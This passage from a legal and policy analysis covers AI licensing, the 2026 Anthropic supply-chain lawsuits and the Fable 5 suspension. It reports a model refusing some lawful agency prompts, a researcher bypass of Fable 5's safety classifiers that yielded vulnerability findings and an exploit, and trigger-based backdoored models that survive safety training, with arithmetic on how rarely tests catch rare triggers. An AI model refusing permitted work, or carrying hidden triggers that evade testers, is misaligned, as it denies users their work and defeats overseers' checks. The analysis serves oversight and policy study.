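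### Is an AI model enough like a reactor?

Engineers agree well enough on how concrete and steel behave to calculate how far two buildings will move in an earthquake. Nobody can calculate from an AI model's training what it will do when a user tries to trick it, so developers have to test samples of its behavior. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. That conclusion holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for requests that the testers left out.

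Criteria for AI are also harder to write, because "resists misuse" has no agreed unit, while a gap can be measured in inches. Vogtle's builders worked on one design for the ten years between license and start-up, but an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time.

Nuclear licenses also change often, which weakens the objection that AI systems change too quickly to license. By July 2022, Unit 3's license had reached amendment 188, an average of roughly one every three weeks. The NRC could keep up because it had sorted the design information in advance. Changes to the most safety-significant parts needed its approval, while the operator could make many others itself after checking their effects. An AI regulator could sort updates in the same way, though retraining a model can alter behavior that nobody meant to change.

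Defenders of licensing can also reply that reactor licensing didn't start with 875 criteria. In 1978, the judges in *Kalkar* doubted that anyone could write rigid safety rules for nuclear plants, and the NRC licensed reactors for decades on a guess about waste. Regulators learned what to measure partly by licensing plants and watching them run. On this view, regulators shouldn't wait for mature criteria before licensing AI, because licensing would help them develop those criteria.

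That history is right, but some of the lessons came from accidents. The NRC expanded its resident inspector program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Lessons also carried over because designs stayed in use. For example, 819 of Unit 3's original entries came from a design that the NRC had already certified for any site. If developers replace an AI model every few months, much of what a regulator learned about the old model may not apply to the next.

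Some conditions on an AI deployment could already resemble Vogtle's list. An inspector can check who has access to a model, whether the logs are complete and how quickly the company can shut the model down. A prediction that the model will withstand an attack nobody has tried yet is more like the prediction about buried waste. A developer might support it with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but a court following *Baltimore Gas* would examine an agency's acceptance of that argument less closely than its check of the logs.

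## Anthropic v. Department of War: two courts on one AI model

In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain as a risk to national security. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion under each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both cases concerned what Anthropic might do to Claude, its large language model, after the military had come to depend on it.

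### A contract dispute over two uses

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and at first officials didn't treat these limits as a security problem. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans.

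On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on March 3.

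### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress drafted what is now section 3252 of title 10 in 2010, when it was worried about attacks on military computer systems through foreign-made parts. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
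| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "manipulate" a product's design or operation |
| Where a company sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost, 2–1 |

A company has 60 days from notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit under the 2018 Act (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

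On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her until she could decide the case. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

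### What Anthropic could do to a running model

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's technical case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines, but he didn't explain how Anthropic could do this. On March 17 he told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

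Anthropic filed declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that the company only supplies the model, which the department or a contractor runs. Once the department deploys a version of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department has to approve and install.

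The government filed nothing to contradict this. In a declaration a week after his previous one, Michael dropped the claim about access and discussed only updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The D.C. Circuit majority did not pursue the question of access either. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said to forget about the kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and in the ruling he answered Anthropic's denial of any "back door" by discussing future versions.

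Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule on written submissions without a trial when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts. Nobody cross-examined Ramasamy or inspected the software for the court. A supplier's denial can be wrong, as it was when Fujitsu's witnesses denied that engineers could secretly change branch accounts in Horizon. But the subpostmasters couldn't look inside Fujitsu's systems, whereas the department runs its own networks and had started an audit of the Anthropic software on them. Lin noted that the department hadn't claimed to find any wrongdoing. The absence of such a claim is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was telling the truth.

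Michael also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The declarations answer this too, because a deployed model doesn't learn from new data. But an unchanged model can still perform worse when people start using it for something else, as with the face-matching camera.

### Can testers find what a vendor has hidden?

Without the claim about access, the government relied on Claude's opacity. Michael had written that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could train its own moral and policy views into a new version without telling anyone. An inspector can't rule this out by reading Claude's parameters, and the same is true of other learned models.

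Anthropic presented evidence that before the department approves a new version, it and outside cloud companies test the model on prompts that resemble its intended work. They compare the answers with a baseline and with human responses, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, and it cited Ramasamy's description of them to support its own case.

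Such tests are more likely to catch frequent flaws than rare ones. Suppose a new version of Claude refused 1 in 100 requests to help plan an attack. With 500 test prompts of that kind, the chance of seeing at least one refusal is over 99% (1 − 0.99^500). A planted response to one rare phrase would be much harder to catch. If the phrase came up in 1 prompt in a million, there would be about a 1% chance that 10,000 test prompts included it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and standard safety training didn't remove the behavior.

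There was a serious argument that testing can't rule out deliberate sabotage, but the government didn't support it with evidence in California. The concern about Anthropic's openly stated values is weaker on technical grounds, because a model trained to refuse a whole class of military tasks would probably refuse them while the department was testing it.

Something like this had already happened in 2025 at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. The government cited this repeatedly in its California briefs. The incident shows that how a developer trains a model can stop officials from doing lawful work even when nobody intends harm. But the users noticed the refusals, Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and the military had a separate version called Claude Gov.

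### What opacity can't explain

The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. She concluded that opacity couldn't justify excluding Anthropic alone, and that the only remaining reason specific to the company was a lack of trust.

The risk of undetected sabotage is *a* × *m*, where *a* is the chance that a vendor secretly alters a new version against its customer's wishes and *m* is the chance that testers miss the change. Opacity raises *m* for every vendor. If *m* is 0.5 for all of them, and *a* is 1 in 10,000 for one vendor and 1 in 100 for another, the second vendor is 100 times as risky, and opacity explains none of the difference. Opacity only makes the department more dependent on its estimate of *a*.

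Nobody measured *a*, and the evidence about it was thin. Apart from the contract dispute and Anthropic's public statements, the main evidence was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic put in the record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Lin pointed out that the record didn't show what the executive was worried about, that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he didn't object to the use.

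In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao took opacity more seriously. Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges suggested AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, was enough. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That worry is reasonable because Anthropic has already drawn two red lines, but a new one announced in a contract negotiation would not be a hidden flaw in the model.

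### Was Claude ready for weapons and surveillance?

Anthropic's reasons for its two restrictions were partly technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also made a policy argument, that existing law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible. The evidence was his emails and the company's declarations. Lin's order attributes Amodei's view to training and testing but cites no error rate for either use.

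Her order also mentions no evidence from the department that Claude was reliable enough. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities, but insisted that no vendor could have a veto. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to object, however reliable Claude was.

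Lin opened her March injunction with this disagreement (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), but her August ruling doesn't decide whether Claude was ready, and it didn't have to. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, which it could do even if Anthropic's doubts about Claude were correct. The D.C. Circuit majority also based its result on what control Anthropic had over Claude, which doesn't depend on how well Claude would choose targets.

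Each side's technical arguments were in some tension. The department argued that Claude was too unpredictable to keep in its information systems, yet it had wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful, including autonomous weapons. It could reply that it feared interference by the vendor more than ordinary mistakes. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet rely on Claude in combat without human control, but also that the department's tests were good enough to detect a harmful change. It could reply that checking for refusals on known tasks is much easier than anticipating everything that might happen in a battle. Both replies are plausible, and experts could have argued about them at a trial.

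### When is training a kind of manipulation?

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 Act covers. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, read the Act as covering the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny some of its functions. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages.

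On that reading, the department needed very little technical evidence. Nobody disputed that Anthropic trains Claude to behave in some ways and not others, or that it wanted to keep two lawful uses off limits. The court could accept all of Anthropic's declarations about deployed models and still rule against the company.

Lin and the majority also disagreed about how much future versions matter. Lin noted that the department controls when it installs a new model, so a concern about a hypothetical one wasn't urgent. Katsas wrote that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The department could keep running a version that it had tested and trusted, but it would fall behind a little more with every release. To use a newer model, it would have to trust Anthropic's training again or rely on another round of tests.

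Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them. A supplier can avoid the problem by agreeing to all lawful uses, but then whether it counts as a security risk depends largely on whether it accepts the government's terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this objection in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

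Henderson thought "manipulate" covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because it follows verbs such as "sabotage". Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly, so she concluded that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover its conduct. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

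The majority's best argument is the change in wording since 2010. Congress already had a law about adversaries who subvert systems, but in 2018 it wrote "any person" and "manipulate" instead. Courts usually assume that different words have different meanings. But the new wording supports dropping the adversary requirement more clearly than treating an open contract term as manipulation.

### Four pages, written in a weekend

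Lin called the administrative record "slim". Hegseth had announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael dated his supporting memorandum the following Monday. Michael was the official negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The only earlier supporting document was a vendor's due diligence report from February 26, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the government claimed.

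Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available, but neither his letters to Congress nor the rest of the record discussed any. An obvious one was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

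The record contained nothing on how Claude works, so Lin admitted Ramasamy's declaration as background to help her understand the technology. She wrote that she wasn't using it to judge whether the department had decided wisely, and that she would have reached the same result without it. The record rule didn't apply to Anthropic's constitutional claims, so she could consider outside evidence on those more freely. A technical challenge may therefore get a fuller hearing if it comes with a constitutional claim.

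The D.C. Circuit had a somewhat later record. On March 19 the department had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials. Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. Anthropic argued that it should have had a chance to respond before the exclusion, but the majority held that any error was harmless because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge".

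Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the designation before her. She found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have cleared this up if asked. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to give the company Hesai notice before labeling it a Chinese military company.

Hegseth's refusal in June is some evidence that an earlier explanation wouldn't have changed his mind. But he had told the public in February that his decision was final, which may have made it harder for him to admit a technical mistake. Hearing from the developer before that announcement would have been a better test of whether the explanation mattered, and would probably have kept the claim about switching Claude off out of the case.

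The majority was also more forgiving about alternatives. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining how each prime contractor used Claude. This practical reason is convincing if the risk is real and urgent, but it doesn't explain why the department would have had to examine every use before considering a narrower option, such as keeping the tested version while it looked for a replacement.

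### How much deference on security?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. Lin wrote that even "maximum deference" couldn't justify the designation, because the department had given no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority treated balancing the risks from a new technology as the secretary's responsibility and found that he had stayed within the law.

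The nuclear cases help explain why the government's change of argument mattered. Under *Baltimore Gas*, judges defer most to an agency's predictions and less to its simple findings of fact. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic can reach a deployed model, which an engineer can check, and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. That is a prediction, the kind of claim courts are most reluctant to overrule. However, the regulator in *Baltimore Gas* had spent years on its estimates and admitted how uncertain they were. Michael's memorandum gave no probability for sabotage and didn't discuss whether the department's own tests would detect it.

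Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, agrees with her that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. He is right that the military needs to know a tool will work when it is needed, but Lin's order left the department free to end its contracts for that reason. She set aside the security-risk label and the much wider bans that came with it.

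### Why the results differed

The two courts split mostly because they applied different statutes. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Lin was also reviewing more drastic measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The standard of review mattered much less, because Lin applied a test similar to the one in the 2018 Act, which lets the D.C. Circuit set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record.

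But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the definitions don't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

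Lin also doubted that officials sincerely feared sabotage, given how they behaved after the designations. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Government lawyers told Lin that they feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, and a deal on new terms wouldn't have solved that. The email is less strange if the risk came from the contract terms, since a deal could have removed it.

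The two rulings barely conflict on how Claude works. Both are consistent with Anthropic having no control over a deployed model and a great deal of control over the next one. The judges disagreed about which of these mattered legally, so a technical expert probably couldn't have reconciled the rulings.

### The appeals

A company can win one case and lose the other because each ruling covers a different designation. The designation under the 2018 Act stays in place, so the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Lin set aside the rest. Neither court reviewed the June 2026 export-control order, which concerned a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

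On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

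In California, the government had already appealed Lin's March injunction. The parties asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the department can win without showing that its tests would miss anything. The technical evidence would matter much more if the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and adopted Henderson's reading. The department would then need some basis for predicting that Anthropic would deceive it, and Anthropic's evidence about pre-deployment testing would be directly relevant to whether the deception could succeed.

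## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, while Anthropic's cases against the Department of War were still pending, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Officials had learned that researchers could bypass the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a changed safeguard. A customer sued in the meantime, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the safeguard had failed or the change fixed it.

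### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards against using the model to find and exploit flaws, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American and British governments and several private groups had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would eventually.

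Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| Date | Event |
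|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| June 14 | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
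| June 16 | The talks reach an impasse |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order required Anthropic to get a license before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

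### What each side said

The government never published the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, although Bloomberg printed the letter on June 16. The public learned the government's case mainly from social media posts and unnamed officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

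Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in its tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer of Kimi.

Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She is the closest to an independent witness, but she got the report from Anthropic. The government may also have had secret evidence. Fortune (2026) noted a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a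 Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Good evidence of that would make the order much easier to defend.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organizations to the list of Mythos users. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was limited to screened users.

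### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But a person who queries Fable 5 never receives its source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

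Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the order was plausible, because some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped build tools for cyberattacks. He argued that this could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop such answers. On his reading, the order's legality depended on a technical condition that the two sides disputed. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

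### A "Hail Mary pass"

In the supply-chain cases, judges could ask whether the government had acted arbitrarily or without enough support in the record. They mostly can't do so under the export-control statute, because a section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly all decisions made under that statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts review the actions of federal agencies.

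A challenger can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected to penalties for carrying goods that it did not necessarily know were restricted. The D.C. Circuit held that an ordinary mistake of law or fact isn't enough for an *ultra vires* claim. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The court called such a challenge "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and ruled against FedEx.

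Eleven days later, a Chinese textile company lost under the same test in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had banned exports to the company based on a finding that it used forced labor, which the company disputed. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic, added that courts owe the government extra deference on national security. He also doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. That doubt would weaken a challenge to the Fable order, because the arguments about "release" and military intelligence rest largely on regulations.

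Under these rulings, a judge could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still uphold the order, because a finding that Commerce had misjudged the bypass would establish only a factual mistake.

Secrecy would have made a challenge even harder. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it would harm national security, and sometimes the case then can't continue. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes how the government recently used the privilege to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software. Intelligence about who had used the bypass would have been an obvious candidate for the privilege.

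### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on models from Anthropic, which wasn't a party to the suit, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute and the president's emergency economic powers, among other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)).

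Fable 5 was back eight days later. The court does not appear to have ruled in Legion's case by early December 2026. Once the order had ended, a judge had nothing left to suspend, and federal courts normally dismiss such a case as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over arms-export controls as moot because there was no reasonable expectation that the government would repeat its action.

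Legion could answer that the government might well issue a similar order again. Courts sometimes continue to hear a case when an agency has stopped voluntarily and could start again, or when that kind of dispute is likely to end before a court can rule. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and this statement supports Legion's argument. Commerce could reply that the order concerned one bypass of one product, and that Anthropic had since fixed the bypass.

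Even a fast court would have made little difference. Judge Lin granted Anthropic's injunction against the Department of War 17 days after the company sued. At that speed, a suit filed on the evening of June 12 would have produced an injunction on June 29, one day before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic also had good reason to negotiate, since it needed the government's consent to resume sales. By June 30 it had promised officials earlier access to important new models and a share of its computing power for government testing and research. No court had to consider whether Commerce could have demanded these commitments.

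### Claims under the Constitution

The statutory exemption doesn't bar constitutional claims, though most of them would have been hard to win. FedEx also argued that the penalties violated due process. The trial court asked only whether the rule had a rational basis and found that it did, and FedEx dropped the point on appeal. Anthropic could have argued more narrowly that the procedure was unfair because 90 minutes and no details gave it no fair chance to respond. The government would have answered that it couldn't wait in an emergency.

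The letter could also be challenged on free speech grounds. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", and earlier rulings have treated published computer code as protected speech. It's less clear that running a model for a paying customer is speech by its developer.

Anthropic could also have alleged retaliation for its public criticism of the government, as Lin found in the Pentagon's case. Secretary of War Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, but Commerce is a different department and was responding to a report of a specific flaw. The claim would still have made the technical evidence relevant. If the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a rival's model, and Commerce took no action against the rival, a judge might suspect another motive.

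### Acting within hours

The best argument for the order is speed. If anyone with a subscription could use a model to attack banks or power grids, attacks would remain possible during two weeks of legal briefing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls the decision to suspend "entirely arbitrary", because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The Cato Institute, which dislikes licensing, thinks the suspension was in some ways worse than a formal system, which would at least require officials to give public reasons. It objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

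The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action may have been legitimate. It would accept Congress giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and access to courts.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the case for speed is about the first few days. Commerce may have had no time to write down its criteria on June 12, but it had time by June 19. Publishing them needn't have revealed the bypass, since a standard can state what a model must not help people do without explaining how someone got it to help. Deadlines for written reasons would have to be short, though. Rasser (2026) suggests 30 days in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, but this order lasted only 18.

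### Had the safeguard failed?

A judge would first have needed a definition of failure. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's method got past the classifiers within this margin. No one disputes that the classifiers failed if they had to block everything Anthropic meant them to block. But if they only had to stop Fable 5 from giving attackers more help than other public models, Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that they did so for the flaws in Amazon's report.

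But those flaws were simple, so the comparison can't show whether the method would have worked on difficult ones. To find out, an expert could collect 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker public models can't, and try Amazon's method on the version of Fable 5 released on June 9. If Fable 5 found none, the judge could be 95% confident that the method works on fewer than about 6% of such flaws, but if it found 20, the government was right to be alarmed.

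The expert would need Amazon's full report and access to that version of the model. Anthropic's records could also help show whether anyone else had used the method. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so records from the first days after release might have been gone by mid-July unless a court had ordered it to preserve them.

There was also no accepted scale for rating the severity of a bypass. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily people can find it. The criteria are sensible, but a judge could hardly have applied them to an order Commerce had issued 18 days earlier.

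### Was the repair enough?

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. A judge would want to know how many attempts that figure rests on and whether they included reworded versions of the method. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). That may still be acceptable, because Anthropic monitors for misuse and thinks the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic gave no figure for these false positives.

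The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, probably has the best evidence. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards their department had found inadequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovConWire reported. A judge would need to read the center's findings and question the people who ran the tests.

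The judge would also have needed to know what the repair was meant to achieve. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the reported flaw. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no AI model has. Another official said that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts might satisfy Sacks, but it would not meet a demand for perfect safeguards or show that the government's defenses were ready.

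## What condition-based authorization of advanced AI would need

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, no rule stated what the model's safeguard had to achieve, and no court ruled before the order ended. Condition-based authorization needs such a rule, people who can test whether the model still meets it, and someone with the power to act on the result. Some of these already exist, mostly in the EU.

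### Who can check a frontier model now

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it sets no numerical limit on those risks. Companies don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can test it, order changes, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

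The detailed procedure took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it, which is far more than the experts in *Bridges* and *Loomis* had. Officials can also make the developer switch off its logging so that it can't see what they are testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, and must consider whether they had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months.

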